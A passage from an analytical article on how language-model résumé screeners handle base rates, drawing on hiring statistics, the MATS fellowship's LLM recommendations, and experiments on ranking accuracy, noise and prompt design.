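Gem's *The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here* reports that employers hire 0.5% of all applicants. Job boards and company marketing bring in 90% of applications but only half of hires, which implies a hiring rate of about 0.28% for those applicants and 2.5% for everyone else. Gem, which sells recruiting software, also reports that referrals are hired at 11 times the rate of open applicants, and sourced candidates at 7 times. For referrals, that would be about 3%. Westmark's *Recruiting Operations Benchmarks* (2026) reports roughly similar rates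 from Ashby's data. In business jobs, employers hired 5.2% of people referred by someone in the same line of work and 3.1% of those referred by someone outside it.

Suppose a screener's "pass" has a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the first section's example. A job board applicant who passes then has about a 0.8% chance of being hired, and a referral who passes has about an 8.5% chance.

Some of the gap may be due to favouritism. Recruiters often know who was referred, and they may give a colleague's friend an interview that a stranger with the same résumé wouldn't get. The channel predicts who gets hired well, but we can't conclude from these figures that referred people do the job better.

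### What moves the rate

The labour market changes both the number of applicants and who they are. In 2025, hiring slowed and people became more likely to apply to the jobs they saw, according to data from the recruitment-marketing firm Appcast reported by HRTech Edge. Among 6,640 companies that use Employ's recruiting software, applications per job have risen from 207 to 258 since 2024, Recruiting News Network reports. Early retention of new hires fell from about 94% to 85% over the same period, so the base rate also moved for labels based on whether a new hire stays. A weak market can lower the share of applicants who get hired while raising the share who could do the job, if layoffs send experienced people looking for work.

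The job matters too. In RecruitBench, a benchmark for recruiting models, pass rates range from 11.8% to 52.7% depending on the position.

An employer can also change its pool by making it harder to apply. At micro1, only 25% of the applicants invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview completed it. Their résumé scores were only 1.4 points higher, on a scale of 100, than those of the applicants who didn't. But when Aka and colleagues checked the LinkedIn profiles of a subsample five months later, 22.4% of those who had completed the interview had a new job, compared with 16.0% of those who hadn't. The requirement seems to have kept people who were searching harder, which would affect the base rate for "accepts an offer" more than the one for "can do the work". An advertisement that names a salary or a strict requirement presumably has a similar effect, since some readers will decide not to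 apply.

The biggest recent change is that language models have made it easier to apply. The best data on this come from Freelancer.com, where clients post small jobs and freelancers bid for them with a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) compared about 61,000 coding jobs posted there before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The average job attracted 29 applications before and 63 after. Each application's chance of winning fell to 45% of what it had been. The extra applications explain nearly all of that fall, since clients still filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate (29/63 × 0.97 ≈ 0.45).

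Meanwhile, the job completion rate stayed at 99% of its earlier level, so one label's base rate had more than halved while another's had hardly changed. AI may not be the only reason for the extra applications, because this is a before-and-after comparison, and the share of applications from freelancers who had never won a job also rose, from 12.5% to 20.7%.

### A changed rate or changed documents

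Language models also change what an application reveals by making it easier to write. Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, grade how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, a task much like a screener's. Before ChatGPT, tailoring predicted who would complete the job, and clients valued it. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs worth $30 to $250. After language models became common, clients gave far less weight to tailoring, and it no longer predicted completion. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without this signal, clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

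Other studies also find that AI improves weaker writers' applications the most, but they disagree on whether this gets those writers more responses from employers. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to Freelancer.com's AI writing tool raised freelancers' chances of hearing back from a client. In *Labor market signals* (2026), better letters brought no extra interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters give little weight. The economist Bo Cowgill argues in Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI could make skill easier to see under some conditions.

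For a screener, more weak applicants and better-written weak applications can look almost the same on the shortlist. Take the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and the screener that passes 90% of qualified applicants and 30% of unqualified ones. In one case, 1,000 more unqualified people apply. In the other, the applicants stay the same, but polished letters double the share of unqualified ones who pass:

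| | Original pool | 1,000 unqualified applicants added | Same applicants, polished letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Qualified applicants passed | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Unqualified applicants passed | 285 | 585 | 570 |
| Precision | 13.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Share of applicants passed | 33% | 31.5% | 61.5% |

Both changes nearly double the shortlist and halve its precision. Adding unqualified people is a case of label shift, so the employer can correct the screener's probabilities by lowering the prior. Polished letters don't change the base rate, and a lower prior can't restore the information the letters have lost, so the employer needs different evidence about the applicants.

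The share of applicants passed is a useful clue because it barely moves in one case and almost doubles in the other. But the share would also rise if the applicants really had improved, so the employer has to see how some of the people it passes turn out. On Freelancer.com, volume and documents changed together, so correcting only for the lower hiring rate would have left a screener that still rewarded tailoring.

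Some recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) said they are now suspicious of résumés that match the job description too exactly. A language model may favor such résumés, given the preference for model-written summaries that Xu and colleagues measured. Résumés can also overstate an applicant's skills. At micro1, 21% of those who completed the AI interview showed no proficiency in a required skill they had listed.

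Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, mathematically derive the best screening rule for an employer when some applicants are much better than others at polishing their materials. As that difference grows, the best rule comes to depend only on things like qualifications and work history. The written material still has some value, and they propose admitting applicants with the strongest records directly while letting some of the others compete on what they write.

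## How far do models' verdicts depart from real outcomes?

For its summer 2026 cohort, the MATS fellowship used a language model to recommend which applicants each mentor should consider. The model recommended "advance" in 91% of cases, and mentors went on to rank 2.8%. Part of that gap comes from the small number of places and from what "advance" meant. Even so, mentors could learn very little from the recommendation, because it was the same for nearly everyone.

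### What each recommendation was worth

At the first stage, the model read an applicant's materials alongside a description of a mentor's work and chose one of four labels: strong advance, lean advance, lean reject or strong reject. Mentors could see the label but made their own decisions. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares the labels with the mentors' ranked lists. (A stream is a mentor or mentoring team with its own research agenda, and "mentor" covers both here.) The comparison has 9,143 pairs, each consisting of an applicant and a mentor that person applied to, and it involves 1,059 applicants and 46 mentors. The last two columns follow from the counts:

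| Model's recommendation | Pairs | Ranked by the mentor | Share ranked | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% | 2.18 |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% | 0.72 |
| Lean reject | 801 | 6 | 0.7% | 0.26 |
| Strong reject | 2 | 0 | 0% | too few to estimate |
| Either "advance" | 8,340 | 251 | 3.0% | 1.07 |
| All pairs | 9,143 | 257 | 2.8% | |

"Strong advance" went to 122 of the 257 ranked pairs (47.5%) and 1,936 of the 8,886 unranked pairs (21.8%). The odds that a mentor had ranked the applicant were therefore roughly twice as high among pairs with that label as among all pairs.

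The model gave one of the two "advance" labels to 97.7% of ranked pairs and 91.0% of unranked ones, a ratio of only 1.07. Knowing that an applicant was labeled "advance" raises the chance that they were ranked from 2.8% to 3.0%. Labeling the same share of pairs "advance" at random would have caught about 234 of the 257 ranked pairs (a recall of about 91%), compared with the model's 251.

"Lean advance", by far the most common label, was evidence against being ranked, so a mentor would have been wrong to read it as a mild endorsement. It covered 50.2% of ranked pairs and 69.2% of unranked ones, so it lowers an applicant's chance of being ranked from 2.8% to 2.1%. The label rules out "strong advance" as well as the two "reject" labels, and ruling out "strong advance" lowers the chance more than ruling out the "reject" labels raises it.

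The labels were still in the right order, with the share ranked falling from 5.9% to 2.1% to 0.7%. As a four-step score, they had an AUC of about 0.64. If mentors had seen only "advance" or "reject", the AUC would have been 0.53, barely better than chance. Most of the model's ability to rank applicants therefore came from the difference between "strong" and "lean", and the line between "advance" and "reject" was placed where it separated very few people.

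These figures pool applicants to different mentors, some choosier than others, so the ratios among one mentor's applicants could be somewhat different. MATS's breakdown by mentor doesn't show those ratios because it combines the strong and lean labels.

### Was 91% the wrong rate?

If we read "advance" as a forecast that the mentor will rank the applicant, the model was correct on 11.5% of pairs. Always answering "reject" would have been correct on 97.2%, so the model falls far short of Meehl and Rosen's standard.

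The model's low precision mostly reflects how many applicants it advanced, and is poor evidence of how well it could tell them apart. On average, a mentor had 199 applicants and ranked between five and six of them. The model advanced 8,340 applicant-mentor pairs and mentors ranked only 257, so even perfect judgment could not have raised its precision above 3.1%. Its actual precision was 3.0%, close to that maximum.

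"Advance" was also a recommendation to look further, and nobody asked the model to predict a ranking. An invitation to a work test or interview would be a fairer outcome label, but MATS reports invitations by applicant, not by pair. If each mentor had wanted to examine 20 people closely, that would be about 10% of pairs, and the model's 91% would still be nine times too high. Advancing most people may be reasonable for a filter that only has to remove hopeless cases, which is how MATS defends the recommendations. But skipping everyone the model rejected would have saved each mentor from reading only about 17 of 199 applications.

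These results don't measure the model's implicit prior, because the labels came without probabilities. The 91% is a selection rate, and a model could label a candidate "lean advance" even if it would assign that person a 10% chance.

The likelihood ratios are uncertain because mentors saw the labels. A "strong advance" may have led some mentors to read an application more carefully or judge it more favorably. If so, the label partly caused the outcome it seems to predict, and the ratio of 2.18 is too high. MATS could test this by hiding the labels from a random half of mentors.

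The model's recommendations also affected who was in the pool. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 133 people with rubric scores normally too low to reach the mentors advanced because of these recommendations. Earlier stages had also removed many of the weakest applicants, and the rest had chosen mentors whose work suited them. Both make it harder for a recommendation to separate good matches from bad ones. In an unfiltered pool, "reject" might have been more common and "advance" more informative.

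A single average rate describes this screener badly, because the share of applicants it advanced varied greatly between mentors. It advanced every applicant for seven of the 46 mentors, but only 53 of 295 (18%) for another. Four mentors account for 57% of rejections. The same model judged everyone, so the differences presumably come from the descriptions of the mentors' work and from who applied.

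The model's rejections were rarely wrong. Mentors ranked only six of the applicants it had rejected, and three mentors accounted for all six. One of them ranked three of the 11 people the model had rejected, or 27%, compared with 14% of those it had advanced. With only 11 people, this difference could be chance, or the mentor may have wanted something the description didn't mention.

The data also warrant caution because the website with these analyses, dated May 2026, names no author. MATS's page for the cohort confirms the 120 places and 100 mentors but doesn't mention a language model. The best corroboration is indirect. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, one of the analyses, credits a colleague by first name with part of the work, and MATS's staff page lists someone with that first name as running the application process.

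The analyses also differ in how many applicants they count as having reached the mentors. The comparison of recommendations counts everyone with a list of chosen mentors, which gives 1,059, while the funnel uses the furthest stage on record, which gives 804. If the other 255 people never came before a mentor, and had applied to as many mentors as everyone else, the true base rate would be about 3.7%. The comparison also includes at least one mentor who had dropped out, which adds 231 pairs that could not have succeeded. Neither problem comes close to explaining the gap between 2.8% and 91%.

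### The rubric score that decided who reached mentors

The empirical track drew 1,683 of the 2,203 applicants. Its model-graded rubric score was 50% research skills, 35% technical skills and 15% soft skills. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that, in predicting whether at least one mentor would rank an applicant, the score had an AUC of 0.82 across the whole track but 0.68 among the 791 people who reached mentors.

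The overall AUC of 0.82 is inflated because the score helped determine which applicants mentors could rank. This track had 1,536 unranked applicants. Mentors had the chance to rank 644 of them, and the score's AUC against this group is 0.68. The other 892 never reached a mentor, and the score's AUC against them must be about 0.93 to produce the overall figure. Most of those 892 were excluded because their scores were low.

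Mentors ranked some applicants whom the ordinary process would have removed, so some of the 892 would probably have done well with mentors too. MATS found that mentors ranked five of the 14 applicants (36%) who went through because they scored in the top 10% on a coding test, compared with 19% of everyone on the track who reached mentors. Mentors also ranked 13 of the 118 people (11%) who went through because a model had recommended them to particular mentors. This leaves out 15 people recommended only to a mentor with a separate selection process. Both groups are small and unusual.

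The 0.68 is also biased, but downward, because most low scorers are gone and the remaining applicants are more alike, which makes them harder for any score to rank. The score's true AUC for the whole track probably lies between the two figures, but MATS can't measure it without letting some low scorers through at random.

With an AUC of 0.68, the scores of good and bad applicants overlap a lot. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* sorts 575 applicants who reached mentors into tenths by score. Mentors ranked 34% of those in the top three tenths and 18% of those in the bottom three. The accompanying text says that applicants near the bottom almost never got ranked, and recommends a minimum score around the 30th to 40th percentile. But by the analysis's counts, a minimum at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 applicants whom mentors ranked. The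 rate also drops from 30% in the third tenth to 2% in the fourth, which is hard to explain by chance and may point to a data error.

Part of the overlap may arise because mentors disagree about who is best, in which case no single score could agree with all of them. In MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, the correlation between a mentor's ordering and the rubric score ranges from −0.60 to +0.88 across 25 mentors. But many of them ranked only five to ten people, and with five people a correlation of 0.5 in either direction is unremarkable, so chance explains much of the spread.

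A mentor's ranking is a decision about an applicant, and evidence on how well the model's scores predict people's actual work is more limited. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found almost no relationship between 87 applicants' rubric scores and their results on a work test designed by the AI company Anthropic. The correlation was 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.26. All 87 had already passed a strict selection, so the correlation could be this low even if the scores are useful.

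MATS also had a model sort the skills of earlier fellows into three levels of expertise. In two cohorts, of 86 and 59 fellows, the number of skills at each level accounted for 5% and 6% of the variation in mentors' later evaluations. Scores from the human-graded review accounted for 16% and 18%. MATS warns that the comparison isn't fair, because the full rubric does more than count skills. The human scores also account for little of the variation, and some of what decides how a fellowship goes probably isn't in the application.

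### Can models recognise the better application?

Researchers need real outcomes to establish whether a model passes too many or too few people. Without them, they can still test its ranking by writing two résumés, one deliberately better than the other, and test for noise by submitting the same qualifications twice. Most published experiments on résumé screening test ranking or noise, so a bad result in one of them does not show that the model's prior about the share of qualified applicants is wrong.

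Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, started from 186 real job advertisements. For each one, a model wrote a résumé with exactly the required qualifications, and then versions with one, two or three qualifications removed or added. Nine models had to pick the better of two résumés or declare them equal. In every pair, the better résumé had everything the other one had and something more. These are the shares of pairs in which five of the models chose correctly, with ranges because two different models wrote the résumés:

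| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |

For eight of the nine models, between 84% and 94% of the errors were ties, in which the model chose neither candidate. The models seldom preferred the weaker candidate. With ties counted as half right, even Llama 3.3 70B would have an AUC of roughly 0.72 on pairs one qualification apart, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 0.95. The weaker models seem to miss small differences rather than get them backwards, which is a milder fault but still matters to an employer whose applicants are mostly similar.

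These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer and larger ones generally did better, so current models may do well on this test. The test is also easier than real screening, because real applicants usually have different strengths, and logic alone cannot determine whether two more years of experience make up for a missing skill. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised résumés that people had posted on a Reddit forum, the share of correct choices fell by 9 percentage points on average. For GPT-5 it fell from 94% to 87%.

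In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) applied the same method to newer models and looked at how the form of the question changes the answer. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and had four open-weight models (models anyone can download) judge each one in several ways, including a yes-or-no decision and a score from 0 to 100.

A model can give a weaker candidate a lower score and still pass them. MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's résumé an average score of 72.0. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the résumé every time. Its scores ranked the two versions correctly, but its threshold for shortlisting was too low to enforce the employer's requirements. A ranking test would have missed this leniency.

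Besides the problem with its threshold, MiniMax-M3 often failed to detect missing qualifications. When Roy and colleagues asked the models directly whether particular qualifications were present, MiniMax-M3 detected the absence of only 26% of the required ones the researchers had removed, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Roy and colleagues then found the score that best separated each model's "shortlist" decisions from its "reject" decisions. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. The first two models would therefore usually shortlist a candidate they scored at 65, while the other two would usually reject one. As at Purdue, switching models without changing the cutoff could change the length of the shortlist.

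No cutoff reproduced every model's decisions well. The best one agreed with 98.7% of Nemotron's decisions but only 78.4% of DeepSeek's, counting shortlistings and rejections equally. Asking DeepSeek for a score therefore screens candidates somewhat differently from asking it for a decision. The experiment had no hiring outcomes, so an employer can't use it to determine whether a cutoff of 53 or 73 is closer to the right standard. But a score of 65 out of 100 can't be both good enough and not good enough for the same job, so at least some of these scores can't mean what they appear to mean.

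Side-by-side comparison has a different problem, which is that the order of the résumés affects the result. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, DeepSeek and Nemotron chose it less than half the time. In groups of four, the strongest résumé did best when it came last. Order has nothing to do with merit, so this adds error to the ranking, but an employer can easily detect it by running each comparison in both orders.

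### The same qualifications, a different result

A screener's scores can also be inconsistent. In *Humanless Resources?*, the campaign group Privacy International describes testing two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. Staff set up ten identical job listings and ten candidates with identical CVs, and had each candidate apply to one listing. They then had all ten apply to a single listing, and repeated the procedure for a second job. Both platforms gave different scores to identical applications. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

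This is pure noise, because neither the candidate nor the job changed. It does not show whether the platforms pass too many people on average. It is also unclear how much of the noise comes from a language model. Talenteria uses OpenAI's technology for some of its screening, but Privacy International could not establish how either platform produces its scores.

Both platforms also scored CVs written by ChatGPT higher than those written by people, although the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities. Staff had generated them from the job description, so the higher scores may reflect a close match with the advertisement rather than the writing style that Xu and colleagues studied. Either way, the employer sees a higher score for the CV with less information.

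More often, two applicants have similar qualifications and describe them differently. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each one's résumé: the original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one in polished AI-style prose, and one with the kind of jumbled layout that results when software extracts text from a file. They checked that the facts stayed the same. Six small open models then scored every résumé separately, and the higher-scoring résumé won each comparison.

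Rewriting the résumés changed 28.5% to 45.6% of the results, depending on the model. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of comparisons, but rewriting still changed 29.6% of its results.

Those rates overstate the harm somewhat. Chen and Xiao count any change as a reversal, including a move into or out of a tie. By design, a fifth of their comparisons were between equally strong candidates, where a change of winner doesn't hurt the employer. They also tested much smaller models than an employer would probably choose today. Stability alone isn't enough, though. A simple keyword-matching program changed only 4% of its results but put the stronger candidate first less than half the time.

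An employer can reduce the noise that Privacy International found by scoring each application several times and averaging the scores. Averaging won't help with sensitivity to wording, because the wording is the same in every run. The employer has to submit reworded versions of the same application to see whether the score changes.

Changing the name on a résumé can also change its score. Roy and colleagues put different Indian surnames on otherwise identical résumés and found no significant difference, on average, between surnames associated with protected castes and others, but individual scores sometimes moved a long way. GPT-OSS-120B scored one software résumé equally under two surnames, but after the researchers removed qualifications from it, the model gave it 55 points under one surname and 78 under the other. The cutoff for that model was 73, so only the second version would make the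 shortlist. Roy and colleagues picked out such cases after seeing the results and found large gaps in both directions, so this looks more like noise than a consistent bias against one group.

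## Can instructions or examples in the prompt change the model's prior?

An employer can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, without data on hiring outcomes or access to the model's internals. The prompt can state the base rate, spell out the employer's criteria, include past decisions, or ask for a probability instead of a yes or no. Each of these changes can affect the model's answers, and criteria and examples seem to improve its ranking of candidates somewhat. The effect on the share of applicants who pass is much harder to predict. In the one experiment below that used real hiring decisions, the best prompt still passed 53% of candidates, while about 30% had actually gotten an interview.

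### Stating the base rate

Suppose a model treats 40% of applicants as qualified, and the employer adds a sentence to the prompt saying that only 5% are. Bayes' rule determines how far each probability should move. The prior odds fall from 0.667 to 0.053, a factor of 12.7, so every applicant's odds should fall by the same factor. On the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), this means subtracting the same amount for everyone. A model can also subtract too little or too much:

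| Response to the stated rate | New probability for an applicant who was at 66.7% |
|---|---|
| No change | 66.7% |
| Half the correct change in log-odds | 36% |
| The correct change | 13.6% |
| One and a half times the correct change | 4% |

Small models from 2024 and earlier mostly respond too little to a base rate stated in the prompt. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models unfinished sentences about a coin flip and measured how likely "heads" was to come next. Every model favoured heads. When the researchers added a sentence stating how often the coin landed on heads, the base models generally still put heads at about 60% to 80%, regardless of the stated rate. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated rate was 0% or 100%, but an employer's real base rate usually lies between those extremes.

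Newer models can err in the other direction. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions could tell if German texts came from a person or an AI, and varied the base rate stated in the prompt. The base models shifted their log-odds by less than Bayes' rule requires, but most of the post-trained ones shifted by more. A screener that overcorrects in this way would become too harsh when told that few applicants succeed. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show which error a particular screener will make.

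In Laubrock's experiment, the models also often gave higher probabilities of AI authorship to human-written texts than to AI-written ones, and no base rate stated in the prompt can correct that ordering.

A model that ranks cases well can still apply a label at the wrong rate, even when the prompt changes. In pilot work, Laubrock had four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge short chat messages, about 80% of which an AI had written. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI under any of the five prompts tested. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the messages with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, so the ratings contained useful information that its verdicts mostly lost.

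If the screener returns only a yes or a no, using the base rate correctly can leave the employer with an empty shortlist. In the example above, the applicant's estimated chance of success falls to 13.6%. If "yes" means "more likely than not to succeed", a model that follows Bayes' rule will reject this applicant and nearly everyone else. The prompt therefore has to state the decision rule separately from the base rate. For example, it could say that 5% of applicants succeed and that anyone with at least a 10% chance should go forward.

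An employer can test how the model responds to a stated base rate, even without outcome data, by running the same applications twice, once with a stated rate of 5% and once with 20%. The model's odds that each applicant is qualified should be 4.75 times as high in the second run. If the odds change much less or much more than that, the employer shouldn't rely on stating the rate in the prompt. Even if the ratio is correct, the probabilities may be wrong because the model may be misjudging the applications.

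### Telling a model to set its prior aside

Another option is to tell the model to ignore what it expects. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) added "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to prompts for Llama 3 8B, which had been getting simple tasks wrong because it favoured common answers. When counting letters, for instance, it tended to answer with a multiple of ten. The instruction raised accuracy from 11.5% to 49.2% in counting and from 12.8% to 46.3% in forming acronyms, but only from 31.9% to 34.5% in decoding a simple cipher. Fine-tuning (further training) on such tasks worked better than the instruction on all three when it changed only one well-chosen layer of the network. When it changed the whole model, counting accuracy reached only 37.5%, less than with the instruction.

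These tasks have one correct answer that the input fully determines, so the model can ignore its prior without losing accuracy. But an application doesn't determine whether the applicant will succeed, so the model needs some prior to reach a probability. If it responds by treating success and failure as equally likely beforehand, its prior becomes 50%, which is worse than 40% when the true rate is 5%.

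Asking the model to think about base rates for itself has had small effects. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 variations on a plain prompt, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions about upcoming events. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. Asking them to start from the historical frequency of similar events improved the score by 0.011, which was not statistically significant.

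Asking for explicit Bayesian reasoning made the score worse by 0.030, a clear effect. It also moved the forecasts further from 50%, from an average distance of 13 percentage points to 20. The models probably became more confident without any new information to justify it. Newer models forecast much better, so the size of these effects may have changed. But all of these prompts left the model to supply the base rate. In hiring, an instruction to consider how many applicants usually succeed would bring back the same prior the employer wanted to replace.

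General warnings about bias are no more dependable. In *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by 4.4% on a group of judgment problems that includes base-rate neglect, although similar prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in a list. The paper's main results don't report the effect on base-rate problems separately. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), asking models to act as a rational investor led to a modest improvement.

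Some of the models in that second study didn't need the help. On ten classic questions about beliefs, including one about base rates, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, and GPT-4 to eight. But these textbook problems supply the relevant numbers and have known answers. A screener has to judge for itself how strongly an application counts as evidence, which is probably the harder part.

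*MoBayes* (2026) offers some evidence from a newer model in medicine, although it doesn't test stated rates. It reports that GPT-5.4, diagnosing patients on its own, did much worse on the rarest third of 49 diseases, and attributes this to training text, in which common diseases appear more often. That may be right, but even a doctor with a perfect prior would miss more of the rare cases, because the same symptoms usually have a more common cause. A system that combined a smaller model with a separate program for the probability calculations performed about equally well on rare and common diseases. An employer could similarly use the model only to assess the evidence, with the base-rate arithmetic done outside the prompt.

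### Adding the employer's criteria

Criteria in the prompt address a different problem, since a model with an accurate base rate can still judge candidates on the wrong qualities. The best evidence comes from Sood's *RecruitBench*, a Stanford student project that tested prompts against employers' real decisions. It covers 1,594 candidates for 18 startup jobs, and 496 of the candidates (31.1%) reached an interview. Professional recruiters had found and screened every candidate before submitting them, so few were obviously unsuitable.

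Sood used GPT-5.2 throughout and tested it on 470 of the candidates. The plain prompt had the model compare the résumé with the job description. One addition was a set of similar candidates whom the employer had accepted before. Another was a persona of the hiring manager, based on a transcript of that manager explaining what they wanted.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Keyword rules, without a language model | 0.545 |
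| GPT-5.2, plain prompt | 0.620 |
| With similar accepted candidates | 0.630 |
| With the hiring-manager persona | 0.660 |
| With both | 0.685 |

The persona accounts for most of the improvement, which makes sense because the conversation with the manager contains information that a model can't get from general text. Even so, a score of 0.685 indicates a weak ranking. The same method reached 0.980 on 26 invented résumés with clear strengths or faults, but real candidates whom a recruiter has already approved are much harder to tell apart.

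The method with both additions accepted the fewest candidates of the four, but it still accepted 53%, when only 30.2% of the test candidates reached an interview. The 53% is not the model's implicit prior, because it also depends on the cutoffs. Sood chose these using the other 1,124 candidates and favoured recall, reasoning that rejecting a good candidate is worse than passing a weak one. A stricter cutoff would have lowered both the acceptance rate and recall. If the scores of successful and unsuccessful candidates followed normal curves with equal spread, passing 53% would give a recall of about 71% and a precision of about 40%. Passing only 30% would make both about 47%, so the screener would miss more than half of the people who got interviews.

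The test is small. Sood gives no confidence intervals, but a standard approximation gives each AUC a margin of error of roughly ±0.055. Differences between methods tested on the same candidates are more certain than that, but the gain of 0.010 from accepted candidates could easily be chance. Among the methods that don't use a language model, accepting everyone should have a precision of 30.2% on the test candidates, but the project reports 31.1%, the figure for the full dataset. The keyword rules may therefore not have been tested on exactly the same candidates as GPT-5.2.

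Some of the improvement may also come from better estimates of each job's interview rate, rather than better ranking of the candidates for that job. Sood calculated one AUC across all 18 jobs, and the share of candidates interviewed varied widely between jobs. If the persona made the model score everyone lower for a demanding manager, the overall AUC would rise even if the order of candidates for each job stayed the same. This would still be useful, because it would mean the description of the manager's standards had moved the model's prior in the right direction. Sood could separate the two effects by reporting the AUC for each job.

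Written criteria alone don't make different models apply the same standard. Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima (2026), in *AutoScreen-FW*, collected 1,655 résumés from a Japanese job-hunting site and had three OpenAI models label each as high or low quality. All three received the same detailed criteria and persona, a careers adviser with 25 years of experience. They still disagreed on 39% of the résumés, and GPT-5.1 gave higher average scores than GPT-5.2 or o3 on content, structure and language. The criteria included, for instance, using numbers to describe achievements, but set no limit on how many weaknesses a good résumé could have, and the models were instructed not to use a fixed threshold. An employer that wants a particular standard probably has to specify the cutoff between high and low quality.

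### Showing past decisions

Examples can show a model where that line is, but they can also make it more lenient. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable, given a reference answer. The prompt included four worked examples, each with a "yes" or "no" verdict. The researchers kept the answers under review the same, changed the examples, and compared the results with human judgments on 200 answers from each of two datasets:

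| Examples marked "yes" | Accepted, dataset 1 (people accepted 56.5%) | Accepted, dataset 2 (people accepted 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets of examples) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Examples that were mostly "yes" raised the judge's acceptance rate to 20 to 30 percentage points above the human rate, but examples that were mostly "no" didn't lower it. In the first dataset, the judge with three "yes" examples accepted 66 of the 87 answers that people had rejected. It was only 1.24 times as likely to say "yes" to an answer people had accepted as to one they had rejected. This likelihood ratio was 1.94 when one example in four was a "yes".

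A model can accept about the same share of answers as humans do and still misjudge many of them. With one "yes" example, the judge accepted 58.0% of the answers in the first dataset, very close to the human figure. But it wrongly accepted 33 answers and wrongly rejected 30, so it was wrong about almost a third of them. An employer that adjusts a prompt until the right number of applicants pass could have the same problem without noticing.

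Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "yes", so "yes" examples pushed it further while "no" examples only offset the lean. Their figures give little support for this, because with balanced examples the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did in three cases out of four. They also used only one mostly "yes" set, and its mix of question types differed from the others. They argue that this difference could not explain such a large jump, which seems plausible, but testing a second mostly "yes" set would have given better evidence.

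The experiment serves only as a warning for hiring. It tested one small model from 2024, and the judge had a reference answer, which a screener never has. More than half of the answers were also acceptable. If an employer's past decisions are 5% "yes", a set of examples that reflects them would be much more lopsided than the set with one "yes" in four, and Ahmad and colleagues didn't test how a judge responds to such a set.

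The risk is greatest when an employer shows the model only its successful hires, which is a natural choice. Sood's prompt with similar accepted candidates did this. Any leniency it caused would be hard to see, because Sood tuned the cutoffs afterwards. Purdue's prompt carried less of this risk because it included about three examples at each of three levels.

But mostly positive examples don't always raise scores. Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima added between three and 20 example résumés to prompts for two small open models, and at least about two thirds of each set were high quality. Agreement with larger OpenAI models rose by between 0.5 and 6.8 percentage points. In one case, Qwen3-8B was given good and bad résumés with o3's scores for each. It became stricter, and its scores moved closer to o3's. The detailed scores may have given it a standard to follow, which a bare "yes" wouldn't. But the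 researchers reported only the best of many combinations, so the gains are probably overstated, and they had no recruiters' decisions to compare the scores with.

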